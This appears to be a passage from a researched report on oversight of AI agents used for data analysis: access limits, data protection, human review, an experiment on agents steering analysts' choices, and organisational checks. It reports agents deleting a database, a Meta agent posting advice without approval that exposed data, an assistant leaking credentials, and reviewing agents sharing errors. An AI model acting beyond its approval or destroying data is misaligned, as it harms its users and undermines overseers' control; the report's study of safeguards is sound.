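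Some agents have their own accounts, with broader rights than the user's. A user can then get the agent to do something the user has no right to do, which security specialists call the confused deputy problem. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving each agent only the access its task requires. It also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out giving any agent access to the salary table.

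A read-only copy would have protected Lemkin's records from deletion, but it would contain the same personal data as the original, so an agent could disclose just as much from it.

Isolated execution means running the agent's code in a closed-off environment that contains only what the task needs, usually with little or no internet access. An agent confined this way could not have searched PocketOS's computer and found the token. But if the task requires a powerful credential, isolation does not limit what the agent can do with it.

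Requiring approval before an agent writes data works only if the person approving understands the command. Grigorev saw the agent propose the command that deleted his database. The agencies say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and they single out deleting important records and sending data out of the network.

Even an agent with no write access can cause a harmful change if someone acts on its answer. In March 2026 an agent at Meta posted incorrect technical advice on an internal forum without the approval of the employee who had consulted it. Another employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they were not authorized to see, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data and further checks by the engineer would have prevented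 the incident.

Spending limits stop an agent that repeats an expensive query all night, but they don't prevent damage from a single command that costs little to run, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

Backups protect data only if the agent's credentials cannot delete them too. Grigorev had never fully tested whether he could restore his. Logs help people find out what happened, as long as the agent cannot edit them. The agencies warn that agents' logs can be long and repetitive, and that an intruder who misuses a trusted agent leaves entries that look legitimate. If a log stores every query result, it also contains another copy of the salaries, which has to be protected.

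### Personal data sent to the model provider

Unless a company runs the model itself, everything in the prompt goes to an outside provider. An agent that prints 5,000 salaries to average them therefore sends the provider all 5,000, even if the report contains only the average. The agent can avoid this by having the database calculate the average and return only the result.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant that needed one access token from a settings file. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, it read the whole file and sent production passwords and a token for the company's human resources system to an outside AI service. The security company NordLayer, which found the leak with its own monitoring product, partly blames the common habit of telling assistants to fetch credentials directly.

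In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company sends identifiable staff or customer data to a provider. The company that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and it remains responsible when a provider processes the data on its behalf. It needs a legal basis for the processing and a contract that restricts what the provider may do with the data. It must also limit the data to what the task requires, tell people how it uses their data, and meet further conditions before sending the data outside the European Economic Area. If the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people, the company must assess that risk first. Replacing names with codes makes a leak less harmful, but the data remain personal data for a company that can match the codes to people.

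The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental loss and destruction as well as disclosure. An agent that deletes a customer table can therefore cause a breach even if nobody outside the company sees the data. Depending on the risk to the customers, the company may have to notify them and the regulator. A backup that restores the table quickly can reduce that risk.

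## Whether human reviewers catch the agent's mistakes

Access limits can stop an agent from deleting a table, but not from reporting a wrong total. The usual safeguard against wrong results is human review before anyone acts on them. Yesil (2026) recommends such review in *AI agents fail at independent clinical data analysis*, where agents planned clinical research well but made silent coding errors.

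The argument that human review makes automated analysis safe depends on five conditions holding for the same mistake: the reviewer sees the decisions that affect the result, can judge them, has time to do so, forms a view independently of the agent, and can change what happens next. Suppose an agent makes 20 serious mistakes in 100 reports, and each condition has a 90% chance of holding when the previous ones do. The reviewer then corrects 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the mistakes, which leaves about eight. If the reviewer sees the relevant decisions for only half of the mistakes, the share corrected falls to about a third.

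### Which decisions the reviewer sees

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write.

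This division suits software better than data analysis, where a small coding decision can change the finding. The strict inequality that dropped 184 eyes from the eye study was an execution decision, and a user could have settled every planning question without considering it. The agent took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100, so it makes many such decisions between user messages.

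A reviewer who reads every line of the final script still doesn't see the analyses the agent tried and dropped. Only a log of all attempts would show them.

### Checking the code and checking the data

The best-known study of how people check AI-written analyses is *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, by Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024). In it, 22 analysts used a tool that showed an AI-written analysis as a plain-language explanation, code, and data tables they could sort and filter. The analysts tended to read the explanation and code first to learn what the AI had done, then use the data to confirm their understanding or follow up a suspicion. The study was small and described the analysts' behaviour, but did not measure how often they caught errors. The AI analyses were also much shorter than those a current agent produces.

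Some mistakes are easier to see in the data and others in the code. In the earlier example of orders joined to contacts, the line of code that joins the two tables looks normal unless the reader knows that a customer can have two contacts, but the joined table plainly lists the same order twice. A wrong filter is often easier to spot in the code. A table of 5,794 eyes looks much like a table of 5,978, but someone who knows that the boundary cases belong in the study can spot the strict inequality that excludes them. A leaking column may look normal in both the code and the data, because the error depends on when the billing system fills the column in, and a reviewer would have to know that already or ask.

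Reading only the report is a much weaker check than examining the logs or code. The language model that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah used to look for flawed research needed the logs and code to do better than guessing. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a similar result from a 12-week study of 936 research agents, in which running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. Both results concern AI reviewers, but a manager who reads only the finished report has no more information than those reviewers had from the text alone.

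Some tools break up the work to make checking easier. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar et al., 2024) compared an ordinary chat assistant with two versions that split an analysis into parts and let the user edit the assumptions behind them. The 18 participants rated the analysis easier to check and correct in the split versions, but people can find checking easier without finding more errors.

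### Whether the reviewer can judge them

People missed many errors in each other's work long before AI agents existed. In a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko, students working alone found 63% of the errors planted in a spreadsheet, even though they had been told to look for errors and the spreadsheet was small enough to check cell by cell.

Expertise should help, and Anthropic's session data offer some support for this. The model that read the transcripts also rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, which could be quite different from their job. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell the agent exactly which reconciliation rules to enforce and notice the case it mishandles at month-end. The company then compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month:

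| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success, with evidence such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the gain came from moving beyond novice level, and deep expertise added only a little more. A background in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This suggests that a sales manager who understands refunds can direct an agent about as well as a programmer.

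It doesn't show that the sales manager would notice a wrong answer. A session counts as a verified success if, for example, the tests pass or the user confirms that the work is done, and both can happen despite a silent error. The ratings may also exaggerate the benefit of expertise. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user, so a session in which the user caught a mistake was more likely to be rated as expert.

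A study of business advice suggests that the benefit of using AI depends partly on the user's judgement. Kim's *AI can boost your business* describes an experiment in which researchers from Harvard and Berkeley gave half of a group of small-business owners in Kenya a chatbot based on GPT-4. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on sales or profits. But results improved by more than 15% among businesses that had been doing well and worsened by roughly 10% among those that had been doing badly. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The stronger owners picked out the suggestions that suited their situation, while the weaker ones tended to follow generic recommendations. The researchers did not assign owners to be strong or weak, so something else about their businesses may explain part of the difference.

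Using an agent may also weaken the skills needed to check it. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, mostly junior software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, versus 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The trial tested people on material they had just learned, so it is better evidence about new analysts than about experienced ones.

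### A direct test of error-finding

The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published social science, has tested how AI affects people's ability to find errors (Brodeur et al., 2025, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science*). It randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, and each team had to reproduce the results of a published article and look for mistakes in it. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let the AI lead and give it as little guidance as possible.

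Teams without AI and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, while the success rate of AI-led teams was 57 percentage points lower than that of teams without AI. Teams without AI also found more major errors, on average 0.7 more per team than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams.

The 57-point gap is out of date, because the teams used the ChatGPT of 2024, and testers have since declared a benchmark on reproducing papers solved. The difference between the assisted and unassisted teams is more relevant here. The assisted teams had similar people and an extra tool, but still found fewer serious mistakes. They may have spent time on the tool instead of reading the code, or accepted its assessment that the code was fine. The experiment doesn't show which. It also tested errors made by human researchers, which may be easier or harder to find than an agent's.

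### Time and attention

Agents produce a lot to read. In Anthropic's data, the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words of output after each instruction, and a typical session had about four instructions. Reading all of it once at 240 words a minute would take about 40 minutes, not including time spent looking at tables. Experts, who are best able to judge the output, also received the most of it. They got about 3,200 words per instruction, compared with about 600 for novices, largely because experts hand over bigger pieces of work.

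Reviewers' time is scarce at Anthropic. By August 2026, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question, approve something or give feedback. Setting up and supervising agents rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Someone with several agents waiting has a reason to approve quickly, although the figures don't measure how carefully people at the company check.

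An agent's good record can make reviewers check its work even less carefully. Kim describes a farmer in China who had long consulted an AI about planting and fertiliser and found its advice useful. He gradually stopped verifying it, then sprayed a herbicide it recommended and lost much of his sesame crop. The same can happen with an agent whose reports are right 95% of the time. A manager who checks ten of them has a 60% chance of finding no errors, and may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

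*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The results are self-reported, and the survey can't establish whether trust caused the lack of scrutiny. Some of that lack of scrutiny may have been justified, since checking every routine answer from a reliable tool wastes time.

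### Anthropic's experiment with analysts

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the important decisions, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The study examined whether experts actually make these decisions or defer to the agent.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave a realistic task to 50 analysts experienced in estimating cause and effect. A fictional farming cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members, and each analyst used its data to recommend whether to offer the service to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. The analysts worked with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8.

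The analysis required four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to make the best honest case for that option without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it. The analysts didn't know that it had been assigned a preference. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate of agreement for each choice:

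| Choice | Options | Analysts who took the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | By each farm's production, or every farm equally | 90% |
| Comparison | Adjusted levels, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

On average, 86% of analysts chose the option the agent favoured, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Some would have chosen that option anyway, so 86% overstates how often the agent changed a choice. Only about 14% chose an option when the agent favoured the alternative, so the coin flip decided about 72% of the choices (86% minus 14%), assuming nobody picked an option just to defy the agent.

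Analysts who had already taken a side before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. ifeng's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With only 50 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

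The analysts' accounts mostly left out this influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% of those who answered the final questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They may not have been hiding anything, since there are only a few standard arguments for measuring yield per hectare, and they were asked why they chose a method, not where they heard the reason. But a supervisor who read these answers would have had little reason to suspect that the agent had determined the choice.

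### How the choices affected the recommendation

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but this influenced analysts less. When the agent favoured offering the service to every farm, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. According to TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, the effect was significant in a simple analysis (*p* = 0.037) but not in the main one, which adjusted for differences between participants (*p* = 0.069). Both tests were one-sided, meaning they looked for an effect in only one direction, and two-sided tests would roughly double the *p*-values. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the agent could directly persuade analysts to make a particular recommendation.

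It probably affected their recommendations indirectly, through their choices of method. By the time they made a recommendation, the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's 3% to 4%, and that estimate depended on their earlier choices. Suppose a large farm grows 1,000 tonnes and gains 1% from the advice, while a small one grows 100 tonnes and gains 7%. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 4% and the service passes. If the analyst weights farms by production, the gain is 17 tonnes on 1,100, or about 1.5%, and the service fails. Both calculations are correct, but the first describes the typical farm and the second describes the cooperative's total output.

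Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's preferences on the four choices of method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They had not planned this analysis, and it covers at most 50 recommendations, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it fits the rest of the results. An analyst could resist the agent's opinion about the service, follow the numbers faithfully, and still reach a conclusion that depended on coin flips.

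### What the experiment leaves open

TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and sound argument isn't giving up one's independence. This is fair for any single analyst, since both options were reasonable and agreeing wasn't a mistake. Still, an independent reviewer should have reasons that would hold even with a different adviser. Most of the analysts would have chosen the opposite option if the coin had landed the other way, and they could have defended it just as well.

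The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect. An ordinary agent may argue less firmly or mention both options, which would probably reduce its influence. The study also covers only one task, one profession and one model. Because the agent never argued for a wrong answer, the experiment measures how much people defer to the agent rather than how well they catch its errors.

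TecnoAndroid describes five experiments on how people respond to wrong AI advice, conducted with 3,132 participants by Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When they saw a deliberately wrong AI suggestion, they admitted ignorance far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. These conditions are close to a worst case, because the suggestions were always wrong, the questions were hard, and participants had no data or code to check.

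Anthropic's experiment also found signs that working with an agent helps. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without one made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and that the 11 took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65. Chance alone would produce such a large gap in errors less than once in a thousand times. But the 11 chose to work without AI and had less experience on average, so the comparison doesn't show how many errors the agent prevented. If the agent did prevent some, a company that banned agents to protect its analysts' independence could end up with worse analyses.

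Deference to an agent's choices may matter more across many teams than within one. If ten teams use a model that tends to choose yield per hectare as its measure, they may all reach the same conclusion, and a reader could mistake this for ten independent confirmations. Anthropic raises a similar concern about social science, where an agent's distinctive choices could shape what researchers across a whole field believe. It is unclear how often this would happen, because agents that analysed the same immigration and election data made widely varying choices from run to run, and a model without a consistent tendency would not push every team in the same direction.

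### Stating a choice before the agent does

The researchers propose, among other remedies, that the agent ask for the analyst's opinion before giving its own. Their results suggest that this would help only a little by itself. Analysts who had already taken a side ended up choosing the agent's option 94% of the time when it agreed with them and 60% of the time when it didn't. A coin flip decided whether the agent agreed, so the average is about 77%, not far below the 86% for all choices. Even that difference may be because the analysts who took a side early were more stubborn or knew more about the question.

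The evidence is better for decisions with a right answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion in *To Trust or to Think*. In one design, people decide first and then see the AI's answer. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI simply explained its answer. But they liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chose its tools by user satisfaction would tend to reject those designs.

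An opinion is more useful if the analyst writes it down with a reason. An analyst who has written "weight farms equally, because the board asked about the typical member" can check whether the agent's argument addresses that reason or only offers a different one. If the analyst then changes the choice, a colleague can see the change and ask about it. Without the note, the final report would look the same whether the analyst had weighed both options or considered only one.

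The researchers also suggest that agents present the case for both options. Turner thinks that carefully written standing instructions can get an agent to list its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before he puts his name to an analysis, he wants to know how the alternatives would change the conclusion. In the farm example, reporting both 4% and 1.5% would let the board decide whether it cared about the typical farm or total output, a decision that belongs to the board. This works only for choices the agent identifies. If it misses that a customer can have two contacts, it will not list the join as a choice.

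### Whether the reviewer can change the outcome

The analysts in Anthropic's experiment controlled their reports and could overrule the agent. Reviewers at work often have less power. Kim has a friend whose chief executive consults AI on almost every decision, posts its recommendations in the executives' group chat and tells them to plan accordingly. An executive who objects to a mistaken recommendation has to contradict the boss as well as the AI. This is a single second-hand story, and there is little research on how often reviewers' objections change a decision.

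The cancelled contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs show how hard it is to judge from outside whether reviewers catch an AI tool's mistakes. The department said that staff reviewed contracts before cancelling any, but the tool had flagged some of the contracts that were cancelled. The reviewers may have judged each of these on its merits, or they may have simply accepted the tool's recommendations. To find out, we would need to know how many of the tool's recommendations the reviewers rejected and why.

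## How organisations divide and check the work

Reading a finished report is the last chance to catch a mistake, and by then changing the method means redoing the work. Organisations can avoid some of this rework by deciding before the agent starts who chooses the question and the method, who will check what and when, and who answers for the result. One person's review of the output is only part of this oversight. If the reviewer misses an order that a join counted twice, a rule that total sales must match the accounts can still catch it. If nothing catches it, a named person is still responsible for correcting the report.

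*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the UK government's guidance on checking analysis of every kind, sets out four roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis and accepts it, the analyst designs it and carries it out, the assurer checks the analyst's work, and the approver confirms that the checking was adequate. One person may hold several roles in a quick piece of work, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

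An agent makes it easy to blur the roles of analyst and assurer. An employee who writes the question, chooses the method and has an agent do the rest is still doing the analyst's job. Reading the agent's code carefully is good practice, but it doesn't make them an independent assurer, so on a strict reading of the guidance, a second person still has to check the work.

### Sorting analyses by consequence

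Suppose a team has 40 hours a month to review the 400 reports its agents produce. Dividing the time equally gives each report six minutes, which is too little to find subtle errors. If ten of the reports affect budgets or jobs and get three hours each, the other 390 get about a minute and a half each. Most of the checking for those 390 then has to be automatic, and the team accepts that some errors will get through.

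The Government Analysis Function sorts analyses with a risk matrix, which combines the likelihood of an error with the harm it would do. Analysts can rarely change what is at stake in a decision, so extra checking reduces risk mainly by making errors less likely. An analysis needs more checking if the method is new or the decision rests on it alone, and less if it is one piece of evidence among many.

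Sorting fails when someone puts an analysis in the wrong tier, or when an analysis changes tier without anyone noticing. For example, a rough figure that an agent produced to satisfy someone's curiosity can end up in a board paper three weeks later. The team then has to check it again for its new purpose.

*Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent at Anthropic that runs as a scheduled job, reads the company's data questions and decides whether to answer each one directly, investigate further or bring in a person. In one channel, the agent answered more than 75% of the questions over a month. This saves a lot of time, but only works if the agent recognises when a question is hard. For example, a question about active users looks easy to anyone who doesn't know that two teams count them differently.

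### Approved definitions and tests with known answers

Anthropic (2026) reports in *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* that agents handle 95% of its business analytics queries, with an overall accuracy of about 95%. As one of the checks behind that accuracy, the agent must first look for an approved definition of the metric in the company's semantic layer, which returns the same number that the dashboards show. This doesn't help with questions that the definitions don't cover, and if a definition is wrong, everyone gets the same wrong number.

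The company tried having a model write the definitions from raw tables and old queries. They looked plausible but contained the same ambiguities they were supposed to remove, and the agent did worse with them than with a smaller set that people had written. Claude now drafts the documentation, and a person owns each definition.

The second check is a set of questions whose answers people have verified. Each refers to a fixed date so the right answer doesn't change as new data arrive. At first, the person responsible for a subject, such as growth, could not announce the agent to colleagues until it got about 90% of that subject's questions right. Anthropic recommends a few dozen questions per subject. With 40 questions, an agent whose true accuracy is 80% would still reach 90% about 8% of the time by luck. It would pass more often if the team kept editing the instructions and rerunning the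 same questions.

Testing also has to continue after launch. Anthropic's agent fell from about 95% to 65% on its tests within a month because nobody updated its instructions when the tables changed. The company now keeps both in one repository, and a program flags any change to the reporting tables that doesn't include a change to the instructions.

User complaints are a weaker signal. Peng and Zhao count thumbs-down reactions and corrections as a rough measure of accuracy between tests, but they also point out that someone who receives a single number in Slack, with no trend line, is likely to accept it if they rarely look at that metric. Silent errors therefore tend to go unreported.

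### Inspecting the agent's account of the data

An agent can misread a spreadsheet before it calculates anything. *Walk Before You Run*, a paper by Yuan, Ranka and colleagues for a 2026 database workshop, proposes that the agent first write a description of the data that lists the tables in the file, the meaning of each column, how the tables connect and which values look unusual. An expert who can't read code could then correct this description before the analysis begins.

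Current models make the kind of mistake such an expert might spot. One workbook held results for pairs of football teams in a grid, with teams along both sides. GPT-5.4 described the ordinary tables but left out the grid, so it missed the links between each pair of teams and the winner. In another workbook, Claude Opus 4.6 found one connection between tables where there were five.

To see whether a better account improves the answers, the researchers ran the same questions in three conditions. The model had only the files, or it first wrote its own account, or it received a correct account that people had prepared. Scores generally rose from one condition to the next, but not always:

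| Task and model | Files only | Own account | Correct account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial model, GPT-5.4 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Vehicle depots, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Vehicle depots, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The table covers the cases that Yuan and colleagues describe in detail, and most of the scores differ by one or two questions. In the last row, Gemini sent surplus vehicles to the wrong depot although its account of the data was correct. The researchers suggest that writing its own account made the model look at the file more closely. If so, it would be better for the agent to write the account and a person to correct it than for the person to supply one. The study did not test this combination or use human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many mistakes an expert would find.

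An account of the data would be a natural place to record that a definition changed partway through a series, which the agent failed to work out in Nesta's tests. It can't reveal a mistake the agent makes later, in a filter or a choice of model.

### Doing the analysis twice

The simplest form of re-analysis is to run the agent's code again on the same data. This can expose a made-up number, but not the join that turned sales of 350 into 500, because the code would return 500 every time.

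A second programmer who writes new code from the same specification catches slips in the first program, such as "more than" where the specification has "at least". Both programs will still be wrong if the specification is wrong. A second analyst who gets only the question and the data can also show how much the answer depends on the method. The two analysts may disagree for good reasons, and someone has to work out which choice caused the difference and whether either answer is mistaken.

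The second analyst should not see the first result until they have finished their own analysis. In Anthropic's experiment, analysts mostly adopted the options their agent argued for, so someone who reads the agent's report first is not producing an independent answer. Running the same agent again does not produce one either. In the eye study, all six runs in two of the products used the same wrong inequality. No re-analysis will find an error in data that both analysts use, such as a shop's sales missing from the table.

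### Provenance and sign-off

Anthropic's agent adds a footer to each answer that gives the kind of source it used (an approved metric, a curated table or a raw one), the age of the data and the owner of the table. A manager who sees that a figure came from a raw table of unknown age has a reason to ask about it before passing it on, though the footer does not make the answer more accurate. The company also labels every query with the conversation it came from and, where possible, the person who asked, and logs which version of the instructions the agent had read. If a definition later turns out to be wrong, the team can use these records to find the answers that relied on it.

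An analysis can be wrong even when its provenance record is complete. If the agent filtered out refunds by mistake, the record will show the filter, but to catch the error someone has to read the record and know that refunds belonged in the total.

Sign-off identifies who is accountable for the result, but doesn't by itself show that anyone has checked it. Anthropic requires sign-off for anything that goes to the company's leadership. Under the UK guidance, the approver examines the evidence of others' checks instead of repeating the analysis. An assurance statement summarises those checks and the known limitations, and should record whether there was too little time for proper checks.

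Even with all of these measures, Anthropic acknowledges that plausible wrong answers still get through and that it has no robust solution.

### Review by other agents

Because people can't read everything that agents produce, companies also use agents as reviewers. At Anthropic, a reviewing agent challenges every assumption behind a draft answer. In the company's tests, this raised accuracy by 6% but used 32% more tokens and took 72% longer. Switching to a cheaper model as the reviewer lost most of the accuracy gain and saved almost no time.

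An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent that wrote the analysis may share its mistakes. Both were trained on the same text, so if one misreads a column called "start_date" as the date of a customer's first purchase, the other probably will too. They usually work from the same company documents, including any that are out of date.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of its analyses, and a reviewer with unrelated weaknesses catches 80% of them. That leaves mistakes in 2% of analyses, and a second such reviewer would reduce this to 0.4%. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of the agent's model, and half of the mistakes come from a misreading that all the copies share. Each reviewer misses those mistakes and catches 80% of the rest, so the first leaves mistakes in 6% of analyses and the second in 5.2%. A third reviewer would hardly change this, so a third approval on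 the report would add little assurance.

There is good evidence that models' mistakes overlap. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of several hundred models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. Choosing a reviewing model from another company should therefore help, though less than one might hope. Mistakes can overlap in data analysis too. In SynthCorp's loyalty-scheme example, Claude Opus 5.5 and the first draft of the reference program both made the mistake of counting members by their current tier.

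The reviewer should also start in a fresh conversation. Ken Tsui found in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) that models often failed to correct an error in their own earlier output but could correct the same error when it came from a user.

The number of errors a reviewing agent catches depends heavily on the material it receives. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Guijin Son and colleagues (2025) gave models 83 published papers with 91 known errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, which is now old, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known one. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's reviewer needed the logs and code to do better than guessing. The best rate, 23 of 25 planted errors, came from the audit in which a model recalculated the results. The studies used different models and kinds of error, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a company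 should have the reviewer recalculate the results instead of asking it whether the report looks right.

### Templates and a critic at Netflix

Netflix combines several of these checks in one workflow. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates effects it can't test in an experiment. For example, Netflix wants to know whether playing a game on its service makes subscribers more likely to stay, but it can't decide at random who plays.

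A person, called the principal, writes the plan, which specifies the treatment (playing the game), the outcome (still subscribing two months later) and the other factors to adjust for. One agent, the actor, fills in a notebook template that runs tested statistical code. Another, the critic, checks the results for flaws and writes a report. The principal can open and rerun the notebook, and remains accountable for the analysis.

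The template always includes two checks of whether the comparison is fair. The balance check is that, after weighting, the treated and untreated groups should differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations on each recorded characteristic. The overlap check uses the propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. If some subscribers have almost no chance of playing the game, few similar players are available for comparison. The workflow removes people with scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the critic has to warn that the estimate applies only to those who remain.

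In one case, the company wanted to know whether a new type of entertainment helped keep subscribers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only the plan, ran a reasonable-looking regression and wrote a polished report. Within the workflow, the same model produced an estimate a quarter as large. The first users of the new product were unlike most subscribers, and the critic flagged the poor overlap. Nobody knows the true effect, and the two estimates cover different groups of subscribers, so the difference alone doesn't prove that the smaller one is right.

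Tests with known answers give better evidence. The workflow analysed 231 artificial datasets, and the critic graded 192 of the estimates satisfactory and 39 unsatisfactory. The satisfactory estimates were significantly closer to the truth. The researchers also used data from a job-training experiment that had raised average earnings by $1,794. They replaced the experiment's control group with people from a general survey, who were so different that a simple comparison suggested a loss of $15,205. The workflow's typical error was still 52%, but the critic certified the result in only one run. With a comparison group from a second survey, the typical error was 19%.

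The balance and overlap checks cover only characteristics that are in the data. If people with more free time are more likely to play games and to keep their subscriptions, and Netflix has no measure of free time, the estimate will be too high even if both checks pass. The principal has to think of such missing characteristics. Chou and colleagues report that the workflow runs more than 100 analyses a month, but they did not test how often principals notice this kind of problem.

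### What organisations manage in practice

Robin Linacre, who develops Splink, a Python library for matching records, has barely written any code in the past year. In *Data Science in the Age of AI* (2026), he argues that people can safely hand over larger tasks when the agent has a stronger feedback loop, meaning a way to gather new evidence and check its progress. He asked one agent to make Splink faster without changing its results. After an hour, it had found a 15-line change that made the Python part 25% faster, and Splink's existing tests confirmed that it still worked. In another task, an agent translated a function from Java to C++ and compared the two versions on thousands of words.

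These tasks suit agents because the answers can be checked against something outside the agent. Even Linacre's most open-ended example, finding a better rule for deciding whether two names sound alike, could be tested against a pronunciation dictionary. A question such as why sales fell in March has no equivalent test, so by Linacre's reasoning people should delegate it in smaller pieces.

Only 24% of companies surveyed for Snowflake's *Putting Agentic Analytics to Work* could evaluate all the insights their agents generated. MIT Technology Review Insights conducted the survey in July and August 2026 among 400 senior data and technology executives at companies with revenues of at least $500 million. Most companies decided case by case what to check, reviewing the riskiest insights first or whatever they had time for. Automated evaluation by other agents was the main method for 29%, and 53%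 expected it to be in two years.

The executives rated agents much better at describing what had happened (83% good or excellent) than at recommending what to do (45%). They also estimated that 48% of insights led to actions that improved the business, up from 37% a year earlier. Snowflake sells such agents, and the survey records executives' impressions rather than checked results, so some of the actions they credited may not have helped. The 24% is more believable than the figures on benefits, because executives had little reason to exaggerate how much they fail to evaluate.

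In Snowflake's *Your AI doesn't know what your company knows*, someone who builds these systems describes an agent that monitored how customers used a product feature. Its first real run returned 15 findings, of which one was useful, two were wrong and 12 were harmless but led nowhere. The writer argues that companies should give agents more knowledge of the business instead of building elaborate systems to sort their output. That would probably raise the number of useful findings. But both wrong findings were marked as high priority, and it took someone who knew the product to reject them.

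### Rules that require a second check

Some organisations must check their analysis, and the UK government's rules are the broadest. According to *Quality assuring analysis*, a guide for government data staff, they apply to anything that turns an input into an output, even a calculation on the back of a napkin. The AQuA Book supports *GovS 010* (2025), the UK government's standard for analysis, and departments are expected to follow the Book's detailed guidance or explain why they haven't. The assurer must be separate from the analyst.

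The 2025 edition added guidance on AI, but mostly treats it as a black box, a model whose workings nobody can easily inspect. That description fits a model that predicts hospital admissions, but it fits less well when an agent writes an ordinary SQL query, which anyone who knows SQL can read even if they can't tell why the agent wrote it. The Government Analysis Function's *Supporting the adoption of AI in government statistics* describes a steering group, formed in early 2026, whose aims include finding gaps in the guidance.

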